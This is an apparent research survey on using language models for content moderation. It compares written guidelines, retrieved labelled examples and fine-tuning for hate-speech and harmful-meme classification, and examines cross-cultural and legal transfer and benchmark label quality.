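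To test this, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women, and moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A revised policy then added four exemptions, including ones for factual remarks about one individual and for legal information, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table lists precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four levels. The first three methods use the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

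| Method | Precision, old policy | Recall, old policy | Precision, new policy | Recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 | 49.8 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt, old labels kept | 64.9 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 77.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned classifier with retrieved examples) | 79.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
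| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.8 |

Under the old policy, retrieved examples beat the written policy by 15 points, the reverse of the result with memes. The examples came from a large library and resembled the post being judged. The difference between low risk, a controversial opinion in a restrained tone, and medium risk, a "clear antagonistic tendency", was also a matter of degree. That boundary is hard to apply without seeing where moderators have drawn it.

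The second row also reports a recent test of examples labelled under another definition. After the policy changed, the outdated examples lowered the model's score by about 11 points. The model still did better with them than with the written policy alone, presumably because 80% of the labels hadn't changed.

CaseLaw's lead of about 17 points under the new policy overstates the advantage of voting, because its library had the new labels while the few-shot prompts kept the old ones. The fine-tuned model's scores also dropped sharply, which suggests that nobody retrained it. A fairer comparison would put the relabelled cases into the prompts too. The lead of about five points over Class-RAG under the old policy is a better estimate of what the method adds.

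Results on memes give some support for consulting similar cases. Pan and colleagues list scores for a fine-tuned model, LMM-RGCL, on datasets it wasn't trained on. It scored 63.5% on FHM and 68.1% on HarMeme with examples in its prompt, and 69.3% and 81.9% when it classified memes with the help of similar labelled ones. Qwen2.5-14B with a written guideline still did slightly better on both datasets.

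### The cost of relabelling

Adding four exemptions to a written policy takes a few sentences, but updating a library of labelled examples takes more work. The policy change affected a fifth of the posts, so if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases available for the library needed new labels. Moderators find the affected cases by searching for keywords and for posts similar to a few examples, then check each result. They would check more than 8,000, because a search also returns cases that the new rule doesn't affect. Lu and colleagues give no figure for hours or money, but at an assumed thirty seconds per post, 8,000 posts would take about 67 hours, and posts with video would take longer.

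The search may also miss some cases, whose votes would still reflect the old policy. The results don't show how often this happens or how much it matters.

A smaller library takes less work to maintain but is less accurate. CaseLaw's macro-F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 cases, compared with 72.3% with 5,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. At the same assumed speed, moderators could relabel a fifth of the 1,000 cases in under two hours. Even this library did clearly better than the written policy in a prompt. But its labels were balanced, and in the full-sized library, macro-F1 fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. On a forum where violations are rare, moderators would have to look through many harmless posts to find enough violations for a balanced library.

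The system that Lu and colleagues call training-free needs no training when the policy changes, but NoteCap itself was trained on 100,000 annotated posts. A smaller platform could probably use a general model instead. When GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the passages and claims, precision on safe posts fell from 85.3% to 80.0%, and the results on risky posts were only one or two points lower.

### When each method has the advantage

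Written rules work better than labelled examples when labels are scarce and the boundary is unusual but easy to state, as is clearest with HarMeme. Rules are also much easier to change. The RedNote risk levels suggest that a vague rule loses much of its advantage over examples, because the boundary then depends on the model's default interpretation of harm.

Labelled examples work better than written rules when there is a large labelled pool to search and the boundary depends on tone or degree. A handful of random posts is a poor substitute for examples selected from such a pool. Adding more random posts to the prompt probably won't help much, since results differed little between eight and fourteen well-chosen titles.

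The effect of model size is less certain. In the YouTube experiment, the two GPT models gained eight to ten points from examples, more than the small open models did. Stronger models may learn more from examples, but the GPT models may also have benefited because a GPT model helped produce the labels. The meme comparison covered only models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, so the advantage of rules over examples there may not extend to larger models.

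The safest plan for the moderators with one afternoon is to write the rules first, then label a few dozen difficult posts to test them. The test will show whether the model applies the rules as intended, and any posts it keeps getting wrong are good candidates for examples in the prompt. The moderators should then label new posts for the next test, because testing on posts already in the prompt would overstate the model's accuracy.

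## Transfer across cultures, languages and legal systems

Moderators short of time might copy rules from a similar forum in another country instead of writing their own or labelling examples. The copied rules could then fail for reasons unrelated to how well they were written.

### Three obstacles

Suppose a forum in Norland copies its hate speech rules from a foreign forum and asks a model to apply them to posts in Norlandish. The model may read Norlandish badly and misunderstand ordinary sentences. It may understand every word but lack local knowledge, such as that "clock-stopper" is a local slur or that a joke about a certain bridge alludes to an attack there. Or it may understand a post completely and still choose a label that Norlanders reject, because they treat jokes about lateness as friendly teasing and the foreign forum counted them as negative stereotypes.

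A better guideline can't do much for a model that reads the language poorly. It can supply some local knowledge, such as a list of slurs, and its purpose is to state what counts as harmful. But a low score doesn't show which of these obstacles caused it. Pan and colleagues present U-CoT+ as suited to diverse sociocultural contexts, but they tested it only on English-language memes, so their results provide little evidence about the language obstacle.

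### The same items judged in five countries

Researchers can separate where people draw the line on hate speech from the effect of language by giving people in several countries the same posts and the same definition. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* with CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Most come from an older, mainly North American dataset. The team found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for terms that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had listed as hateful in their own countries.

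Five people from each of these countries and five from the United States labelled every post, and each country's label was the one most of its five labellers chose. They all first read the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks and "pejorative or discriminatory language" aimed at people because of who they are. According to *Explain the Flag* (2026), this definition is broader than purely legal ones, which often require explicit incitement to violence.

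In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) used the same definition for 300 memes. They took English memes from a captioning website and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers checked the translations. People in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled the version in their own language. The table compares the two datasets, and its last two rows show how often GPT-4 (for the posts) and GPT-4o (for the English memes) gave the same label as the majority of a country's annotators.

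| | CREHate (posts) | Multi3Hate (memes) |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest pair | Australia and Britain, 83.7% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Lowest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | US and India, 67% |
| Two random groups of mixed nationality | 81% | 79% |
| Country the model matches best | US, 80.6% | US, 75.8% |
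| Country the model matches worst | Singapore, 74.7% | India, 63.1% |

Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two groups of five at random and compared their majorities. The groups agreed on about 81% of posts, and two countries would agree equally often if nationality made no difference. Agreement is two points lower for the average pair of countries and seven points lower for Singapore and South Africa. Culture matters, but people disagree about many of these posts whatever country they come from.

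The gap is larger for the memes. American annotators called 51% of them hateful and Indian annotators 60%, and the two groups disagreed on 33%, so about 21% of the memes were hateful only to the Indian annotators and about 12% only to the Americans. A copied American guideline would therefore be too lenient for India on some memes and too strict on others, and making it uniformly stricter would fix only the first problem.

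Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries why the two countries' annotators disagreed. Sensitivity about minority groups and differing social norms made up 53.6% of the explanations, which suggests that the annotators drew the line for harmful content in different places. Another 31% concerned historical or political context, or stereotypes that don't exist in the other country, which is closer to a lack of local knowledge. Translation errors made up 5.2%, and the rest were ambiguous cases. Each annotator was reading a first language, though, so language would probably be a bigger obstacle for a model.

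Recognising a hateful meme can depend on local knowledge. Only the German annotators called a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees followed. Someone who has never heard of that night sees a harmless caption, and no general rule about stereotypes would help them recognise it as hateful.

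Familiarity with a culture doesn't always make annotators stricter. In the CREHate dataset, most Australian and British annotators labelled a post from Singapore complaining that Malays act "holier than thou" as hate speech, but most Singaporean annotators did not. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and found that the most common causes of disagreement were sarcasm and annotators' own views on divisive topics.

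### Whose judgements the models match

GPT-4 matched American labels on CREHate best and Singaporean ones worst. Noisier Singaporean labels don't explain the whole gap. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. On the memes, five large models also matched American labels best in 42 of 50 combinations of model, caption language and input format. They matched Indian labels worst in 30 of the 50.

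GPT-4 agreed with the majority in Singapore slightly more often than the majority in South Africa did. GPT-4o agreed with the majority in India only four points less often than the majority in the United States did. The models therefore did about as well as a group of foreigners would have, which is a modest standard but means that their failure was not unusual.

The American lean may also have a simpler cause than culture. American annotators called the fewest memes hateful, so a model that flags too few memes would match them best even if it had no cultural bias toward the United States. Not every model showed this lean, either. On the 600 CREHate posts collected outside the United States, the older model Flan-T5 matched Singaporean labels best and American ones worst.

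Both teams tried the simplest fix, naming the country in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its accuracy on Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Naming a country changed between 6.5% and 8% of its answers, but the changes didn't bring them closer to the labels from that country's annotators. On the memes, naming the country lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for Germany, Mexico, India and China by between 1.4 and 2.8 points. Writing the prompt in the local language made no significant difference. However, a 2024 study by Masud and colleagues found that geographical cues can improve agreement with regional labels.

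However, neither team wrote any country's norms into the prompt. When a prompt only names a country, the model has to rely on its training for what people there find hateful, whereas a guideline would include that information. Lee and colleagues say that background information about a country might give different results.

### Eight languages other than English

*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) shows the language obstacle more clearly. It compares four prompted multilingual models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with two smaller models fine-tuned on each language's own dataset. The researchers chose datasets that define hate speech in roughly the same way, as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, and also used versions of HateCheck in seven of the languages. The table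 shows the best macro-F1 for each approach on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Language | Real posts, fine-tuned | Real posts, prompted | HateCheck, fine-tuned | HateCheck, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| German | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| French | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |
| Turkish | 92.7 | 81.8 | – | – |
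| Hindi | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting on real posts in five of the eight languages, but prompting did better on HateCheck in all seven languages tested. Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that large models generalise better in controlled tests, and that training on local data helps more with real posts because they depend more on culture.

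The size of the HateCheck gap is partly an artefact. Only about 31% of the sentences in the English version are harmless, and a model that called every sentence harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 24. The fine-tuned models scored close to that in French, Hindi and Arabic, the three languages whose datasets have the lowest shares of hateful posts (11% to 23%). The models had probably learned from these datasets that hate is rare, whereas it is common in HateCheck.

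The last column is the most relevant to the language obstacle. HateCheck tests similar abilities in each language under one definition, so the line between hateful and non-hateful content and the role of local events should vary little. Prompted models scored between 84 and 90 in the five European languages but only 72 in Arabic and 66 in Hindi, most likely because they understand those two languages less well. Several of the prompts already contained a definition of hate speech, so a clearer one probably wouldn't close the gap. Newer and larger models may have narrowed it.

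Translating posts into English first is a more direct remedy. Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dey and colleagues in which translation worked better than prompting in the original language for three South Asian languages with little data. But translation can remove what makes a post harmful. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety model for Southeast Asia, machine translation is poor for many of the region's languages and often leaves out sensitive local topics, such as traditions and history.

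The study's other main finding is that different languages often need different styles of prompt. With no examples in the prompt, Llama did best in Spanish when told to act as a classifier, in Portuguese when given the role of a community moderator, and in Hindi when asked to reason step by step. But the best prompt differed just as much between models. In Spanish, Qwen did best when it translated the post first, and another model, Aya, did best with a definition. With so many prompts and at most 2,000 test posts per language, some prompts must also have come out best by chance. The results are a good reason to test several prompts in a new language, but they are weaker evidence that Spanish itself suits a particular kind of prompt.

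The choice between prompting and fine-tuning can depend on how many labels are available. Prompting was competitive when the fine-tuned model had only 100 to 200 training posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi or 600 to 700 in German.

A community could also borrow labelled posts from another language. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 on each of 14 languages in turn and tested it on all of them. A model trained on Urdu posts scored 85 on Hindi, the same as one trained on Hindi posts. A model trained on English scored 78 on French, compared with 94 for one trained on French, and a model trained on Chinese scored only 38 on Arabic. Most of the datasets defined hate speech in similar terms, so a shared definition was not enough to make the examples transferable. Similarity between languages predicted success better than any other factor Bokaei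 and colleagues measured. They hypothesise that shared culture also plays a part.

### A rule base from a Chinese platform

Unlike these experiments, *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave a model detailed local rules. Its 6,000 items are split equally among six categories: gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud, illicit advertisements and content that breaks no rule. The harmful items come from the violation records of a large Chinese social platform.

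Three professional annotators wrote the rules while checking the records, starting each category with an empty list. They kept a record if it matched an existing rule, added or revised a rule if the record belonged in the category but matched none, and discarded the record if it didn't belong. The resulting rules cover tricks that an outsider would miss. For example, Chinese users avoid filters by swapping a word for one that sounds similar, so an insult about someone's mother may appear to mention a piano.

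The next table shows F1 by category. The first two columns of figures show the average across the eight larger models in the study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The other columns show results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Category | Larger models, no rules | Larger models, rules | Qwen 7B, no rules | Qwen 7B, rules | Qwen 7B, fine-tuned with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
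| Gambling | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Pornography | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Abuse | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Fraud | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Illicit advertisements | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| No violation | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The rules helped the larger models most with gambling and illicit advertisements. They made almost no difference to detecting abuse, which includes hate speech and is the category most similar to the models' training data. The rules seem to have supplied more knowledge of one platform's violations than of Chinese culture, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gained as much as GPT-4o (0.07 each).

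Small models gained little from having the rules in the prompt, but much more from fine-tuning on examples written from the rules. With the rules in the prompt, Qwen's macro-F1 rose by 0.05 with 7 billion parameters and by 0.01 with 3 billion, and fell from 0.09 to 0.07 with half a billion. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o write 3,000 artificial items per category, specifying an author, a style, an evasion trick and the rule to break, and fine-tuned the small models on these items. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models both reached 0.77, close to GPT-4o's score with the rules in its prompt. When GPT-4o wrote the training items without seeing the rules, the same two models reached only 0.59 and 0.57, even though their own prompts still included the rules.

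All these gains are probably overestimates, because the annotators wrote the rules to cover the same items that later served as the test. A new month's violations would include tricks that no rule mentions. The harmless items come from a collection of chatbot responses, not from the platform, so the benchmark can't measure how often the rules lead a model to flag ordinary users' posts. Without a comparison set of rules from another country or platform, no one can calculate a transfer loss.

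### One set of tweets under three laws

National laws look like ready-made local guidelines, and they reflect differences in values. According to *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019), when free speech and human dignity conflict, American law tends to put free speech first, while the law of European Union countries tends to put dignity first.

In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested laws as guidelines. They took 100 English tweets that crowdworkers had labelled hateful and asked three people trained in criminal law, criminology or European law whether each tweet was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The experts spent about three hours studying the laws and seven judging the tweets.

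The experts often disagreed about whether a tweet was prosecutable. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), averaged 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law, but only 0.19 for Greek law. For example, two experts saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third considered the political climate and the reference to the border between the United States and Mexico, and called the tweet prosecutable. All three applied the same legal text, but it didn't specify how much context to consider.

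Splitting a law into smaller questions doesn't remove this problem. The team cites Zufall and colleagues (2022), who turned European Union law into a series of yes-or-no decisions for German posts. Annotators agreed fairly well on who the target was and what the post did (kappa between 0.52 and 0.70), but less on whether it was punishable (0.33 to 0.43).

Korre's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, gives fuller results for models. The models predicted how many of the three experts, from 0 to 3, would call a tweet prosecutable. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true numbers. The table shows results for Qwen2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 12 labelled examples in its prompt.

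| Law | Tweets prosecutable by majority | Error if every answer is 0 | Qwen2, no law | Qwen2, law in prompt | Best fine-tuned BERT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 20 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Italy | 25 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| UK | 19 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Adding the law lowered Qwen2's error for Italy and the UK but not for Greece. Korre correctly concludes that including the legislation reduces errors in most cases, but the errors were large to begin with. Answering 0 for every tweet would have beaten Qwen2 on the Greek and British labels, even when its prompt contained the law. The examples may be part of the reason, since they represented all four answers equally when 0 was by far the most common. The fine-tuned models, which trained on the other 99 tweets each time, did better under every law.

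The laws also set a different standard from the one most platforms want. The original annotators considered all 100 tweets hateful, but under each law, at most a quarter had a majority of experts in favor of prosecution. A forum that used its country's criminal law as a guideline would therefore leave up most of what its members find hateful. A law may also have surprising gaps. The Italian one doesn't cover gender, although many of the tweets attack women.

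### Definitions that have already crossed borders

Researchers often transfer guidelines between cultures without testing the effect. Korre and colleagues collected 493 hate speech definitions from over 100 cultures and found that 17 of 30 research papers had taken their definition from another paper, a law or a platform. The platform policies were the same text translated into different languages. A dataset's own definition may therefore come from a different culture than the people who labelled it.

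A dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets uses a definition written by Nockleby in 2000. Korre's thesis compares this definition with Israeli, Syrian and Jordanian laws as prompts for Llama 3. The definition covers gender and sexual orientation, which the three laws do not. Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.74 with either the Israeli or the Syrian law and 0.67 with the Jordanian law, but only 0.32 with Nockleby's definition.

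This result is probably not strong support for local definitions. The thesis doesn't identify the test posts for this comparison, but the counts fit the 500 English posts from the social network Gab used in the same chapter. If those were the test posts, the experiment has nothing to do with Levantine culture. The Syrian law mentions only race, so a close match with the labels can't explain its success. The borrowed definition has the broadest list of protected groups, yet the model seems to have flagged only about 55 posts with it. Broad definitions had the opposite effect in Casanova and colleagues' experiment. Something else in the wording or format of the prompt may have caused the low score.

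### The experiment that is still missing

The most informative test would hold a model's guideline fixed and change only the culture, or hold the posts fixed and change only the culture the guideline was written for. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test on social media posts in any language, including African and Southeast Asian ones. The search did not include separate queries for work on South Asian languages.

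The closest work concerns chatbots. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tests models on harmful requests and responses from seven Southeast Asian countries, using a safety policy that mentions "cultural consideration". On one set of responses about local culture, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an F1 of 73.9 for Thailand, 45.5 for Indonesia and 12.5 for Myanmar. The items also differ by country, so the gaps could come from language, local knowledge or harder items. A version of Gemma adapted to the region averaged 43.0 across the seven countries, and the ordinary version averaged 44.2. *AfriGuard* (2026) applies consistent safety labels to requests in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. That would suit a test of a fixed guideline, but these are also requests to chatbots.

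AfriHate, a dataset of social media posts in 15 African languages, is one candidate for testing transfer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes the dataset's labels as "abuse", "hate" and "neutral", with three or four annotators per post. In five of the languages, including Amharic and Somali, some posts have a two-to-two tie, which counts as hate. This tie rule alone could make a model seem too lenient in those languages.

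CREHate may be the best place to start, since it has labels from five countries for the same English posts. Researchers could write a guideline for each country from half of the posts and test all five guidelines against all five sets of labels on the other half. That would give a transfer loss for every pair of countries. The losses would probably be small. GPT-4's accuracy on American and Singaporean labels differed by only six points, and a perfect Singaporean guideline might do no more than close that gap.

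### What local rules could change

Local knowledge is hard to fit into a short guideline because it is extensive and changes quickly. *Mod-Guide* (2026) stores it outside the guideline, in a collection of texts from Indigenous ethnic and religious minority communities. The system retrieves relevant passages for each post, and new slurs can be added without changing the rules. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) recommends that researchers regularly revise annotation guidelines with the affected communities, because norms also change.

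The same slur can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of belonging within the group, so even a complete list of slurs wouldn't show how a word is being used. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines whether prompts can make models account for this difference. A guideline can make an exception for in-group use, but the model still has to infer who is speaking, often from a single post.

When communities disagree about what counts as harmful, a guideline could keep the rules they share and change only a local supplement. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) uses this structure to judge whether chatbot answers are safe for children. The judging model always receives the universal requirements, and for some tests it also receives a particular country's rules on matters such as family and privacy. The researchers wrote the country rules from public sources and checked that none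 overrode the universal requirements. A hate speech guideline could be divided the same way, with threats in the shared part and jokes about politicians or religion in the local one.

A country may be too large a unit for deciding the local part of a guideline. Lee and colleagues point out that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities who may judge the same post differently. Agreement among its annotators was the lowest of the five countries, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and even the American figure was only 0.46. Whoever writes a national guideline would have to choose some people's judgments over others'. The members of a single forum have at least chosen to share a space, so they are more likely to agree on a written rule.

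## Whether benchmark scores can show that a guideline transfers

Any test of a written guideline produces a score against somebody's labels. A guideline can raise that score by explaining what is harmful, or by describing the habits of the people who labelled one dataset. These two effects are hard to tell apart on HarMeme, where guidelines raised the score by far the most in the meme experiments.

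### What the guideline changed on HarMeme

Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on HarMeme's 354 test memes rose from 59.6% to 83.6% with the guideline. Only one set of counts fits both the accuracy and the macro-F1 that Pan and colleagues report.

| | No guideline | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful memes caught, out of 124 | 33 | 95 |
| Harmless memes wrongly flagged, out of 230 | 52 | 29 |

Without the guideline, the model did worse than a rule that calls every meme harmless, which would score about 65%. Of the 85 memes it flagged, 39% were harmful, compared with 35% of the whole test set, so its choices were almost unrelated to HarMeme's labels.

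A lower threshold for flagging can't explain the improvement, because it would have increased false alarms along with correct detections, and false alarms fell by almost half. The guideline changed which memes the model flagged, something most of the definitions in the text experiments don't seem to have done.

### A concept of harm or a labelling convention

*Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov et al., 2021), which introduced the HarMeme dataset, defines harm broadly enough to include defamation and damage to someone's public image. Its annotation instructions count mocking or ridiculing a person or an idea as harm, and mention political satire as one form harm can take. A model that flags a joke about a president's response to the pandemic is applying those instructions as written.

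The annotators also had to learn this idea of harm. In a trial on 200 memes, their agreement averaged only about 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, and it reached about 0.70 in the final annotation. A separate group of experts later matched 90.7% of the test labels. On this reading, the guideline conveyed the idea to the model roughly as training conveyed it to the annotators, and a platform with an equally broad idea of harm could reuse the guideline.

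The other reading starts with the search phrases Pramanick and colleagues used to find the memes, which included "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes" and "US Election and COVID Memes". The resulting dataset had many pictures of Donald Trump, mostly in memes labelled harmful, and the best classifier they trained learned to rely on his face. It classified one harmless meme as "very harmful", and a tool for explaining its decisions highlighted the face as the reason. *MOMENTA* (2021), which extended the work to general political memes, also found that politicians' names were prominent in the text of harmful memes.

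Pan and colleagues' guideline lists common ways of mocking Trump and Biden, and says that jokes about the pandemic "might be considered harmless" if they involve no politician or celebrity. This comes close to stating the classifier's shortcut. One test meme imagines aliens watching Earth as a television series in which Trump catches COVID-19. The guided model found no slur or insult in the meme, but still classified it as harmful because it fitted the guideline's pattern of mocking his handling of the pandemic. The dataset also labels the meme harmful, though few platforms would want to remove such a joke.

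A rule about politicians can't explain all the harmful memes the model caught. Only 59 of the 124 harmful test memes target an individual, so at least 36 of the 95 that the model caught with the guideline target an organisation, a community or society in general. But a meme aimed at a community can also show a politician, and the model caught 33 harmful memes without the guideline.

Both readings predict a high score on HarMeme, so the score can't show which is correct. One way to test them would be to replace the guideline with a single sentence, "A meme is harmful if it mocks a politician". If that sentence produced most of the 24-point gain, the rest of the guideline added little. Counting false alarms separately for harmless memes with and without politicians would show whether the model was relying on the politician's presence.

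Much of the gain on HarMeme seems more likely to come from the guideline conveying that dataset's labeling conventions. Harm-P uses the same annotation procedure and a very similar definition of harm, yet its guideline added at most 5.4 points. If damage to public image were easy to explain in writing, that gain should have been larger. The HarMeme result is still encouraging for a platform that wants a model to follow its own conventions, but it is poor evidence that the same text would help elsewhere.

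### Guidelines refined on sample memes

Pan and colleagues' writers refined their guidelines on sample memes. Even if every sample came from the training portion of a dataset, the test memes were found through the same searches and labeled by the same annotators, so refining a guideline on the training memes also fits it to the test memes.

Some later choices relied more directly on labelled results. When Pan and colleagues combined several models' predictions, they chose a voting rule based on how well they thought each guideline matched the memes labelled harmful. They had high confidence in the HarMeme and PrideMM guidelines and low confidence in those for Harm-P and MAMI. A new platform without labels couldn't choose its voting rule this way. Casanova and colleagues cite Baumann and colleagues (2025), who use the term "LLM hacking" for the way such configuration choices can change a study's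 conclusions.

Choosing a guideline version that scores well by luck can inflate accuracy less when the test set is larger. On HarMeme's 354 memes, the standard error of an accuracy score near 84% is about 2 points, so this choice could not produce a gain of 24 points. On MultiOFF's 149 memes, the standard error is about 4 points, nearly as large as the guideline's whole gain there.

Researchers can detect overfitting by freezing the guideline's text, then collecting new memes and measuring the gain again. If the gain shrinks sharply, part of it came from refining the guideline on the original memes. A platform can reasonably refine rules on its own posts, but it shouldn't expect the same score on later ones.

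### Exceptions that describe the annotators

An exception in a guideline can state a real policy. *ToxiFrench* (2025), which introduces a dataset of French comments, counts vulgar language as toxic only if it is meant to attack or harm someone. Its model therefore disagrees with other datasets' labels on some insults. A forum could justify this exception without referring to any dataset's labels.

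HarMeme's exception for jokes without a politician is harder to defend. Pramanick and colleagues' instructions contain no such exception, and they include harm to communities and to society. Communities and society are the targets of 58 of the 124 harmful test memes. A pandemic joke that blames Chinese people might not show a politician. The exception probably describes which jokes the annotators tended to label as harmless.

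The MAMI guideline has a similar clause. It gives examples of harmful stereotypes about women and classes other slightly negative portrayals as harmless. This may improve agreement with MAMI's annotators, but a model following the clause would also ignore any stereotype the writers hadn't listed.

Removing one exception at a time and testing on several datasets would show whether each exception helps beyond its original dataset. An exception that helps only there reflects either that dataset's policy or a bias in its labels. To find out which, the researchers could take the memes whose label the exception changes and ask new annotators to judge them by the dataset's published rules, without seeing the exception or the old labels.

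### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Researchers have suspected errors in meme datasets for years. *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) found memes in the Facebook dataset that seemed mislabelled, including one labelled harmless that appeared to attack Catholics and priests. Pan and colleagues give examples of possible errors in the Facebook dataset, PrideMM and Harm-P.

The highest count of rejected labels comes from *VModA* (2025), which presents a system for moderating images under changeable rules. Its annotators rejected 525 of the 683 HarMeme labels they checked and 356 of the 489 from the Facebook dataset. Error rates this high aren't plausible for the whole datasets. If three-quarters of HarMeme's labels were wrong by any widely shared standard, Pramanick and colleagues' separate experts could hardly have agreed with 91% of them. The checked memes may have been disputed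 ones, or the annotators may have defined harm more narrowly.

*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) gives a better sense of how much labels depend on definitions. For the MemeMind dataset, its team relabelled memes from five existing datasets under a single set of categories. The share of labels that changed ranged from 2.26% to 36.54%, which the team attributes mainly to differences in definitions and labelling criteria. Most of the replaced labels were therefore not mistakes under the original rules.

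Random errors make a guideline look less useful than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a yes-or-no task is $a$, and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's answers. The measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

because a right answer counts as right when the label is right, and a wrong answer counts as right when the label is wrong. Subtracting the score without a guideline from the score with one gives

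$$\text{measured gain} = (1-2e)\times\text{true gain}$$

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8. Consistent errors are more misleading because a guideline can describe them. If a forum's annotators always overlooked insults to Norlanders' religion, adding an exception for such insults to the guideline would raise the score but make moderation worse.

The remedy is to have several new annotators relabel a random sample under the published rules, without seeing the old labels. An old label is probably wrong if the new annotators agree on a different one. If they disagree with each other, either the rule is unclear or people honestly differ, and no single label can serve as the right answer.

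### Test data that the models have seen

All of these public datasets could be in a model's training data. *ToxiFrench* treats its comparison on two public test sets only as a sanity check, partly because the other models may have trained on them. Llama 3 may also have trained on HateCheck.

A model that had memorised a test set's labels would score well without a guideline, so adding one could improve its score less. On HarMeme, the unguided model scored poorly, below a rule that labels everything harmless. Memorisation could inflate the gain from a guideline only if the guideline's wording helped the model recall the labels. This could conceivably happen when the guideline copies a definition published with the data, and it would make a dataset's own definition look better than one swapped in.

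Casanova and colleagues' memorisation test doesn't rule this out, because it measured whether models could continue a post, not whether they knew its label. A stronger check would compare the gain on old posts with the gain on posts written after the model's training ended. The new posts could also be used to test for overfitted guidelines, but a smaller gain on them wouldn't show which of the two problems caused it.

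Contamination can also affect fine-tuned competitors. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) reports that Harm-P originally contained duplicate memes across its data splits, and says it is the first study to report results on a corrected version. Earlier classifiers that scored above 90% may therefore have been trained on some of the test memes. This could also explain their lead of more than 25 points over the guided model, which was not trained on Harm-P.

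### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would need at least three communities with different ideas of harm. For each one, writers would base a guideline on the community's account of what it objects to, without seeing the posts used for testing. One model would then label every community's posts under each guideline, using the same prompt template throughout. It would also label all the posts with no guideline.

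The original labels show whether a borrowed guideline works for the new community, but not why it fails. Suppose a political forum's guideline does badly on the Norland forum's posts. The model may be misapplying the rules to unfamiliar posts, or it may be applying them correctly and flagging posts that Norlanders don't mind. To tell which, people need to relabel the Norland posts under the political guideline.

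These annotators shouldn't see the old labels or any model's answers. *HarmTrace* (2026) is a useful precedent. It relabelled memes from four datasets under one scheme, with three models proposing annotations before human experts worked on each meme. The models' suggestions could have swayed the experts, so the team ran an audit of 200 memes in which annotators received only the meme and the guideline.

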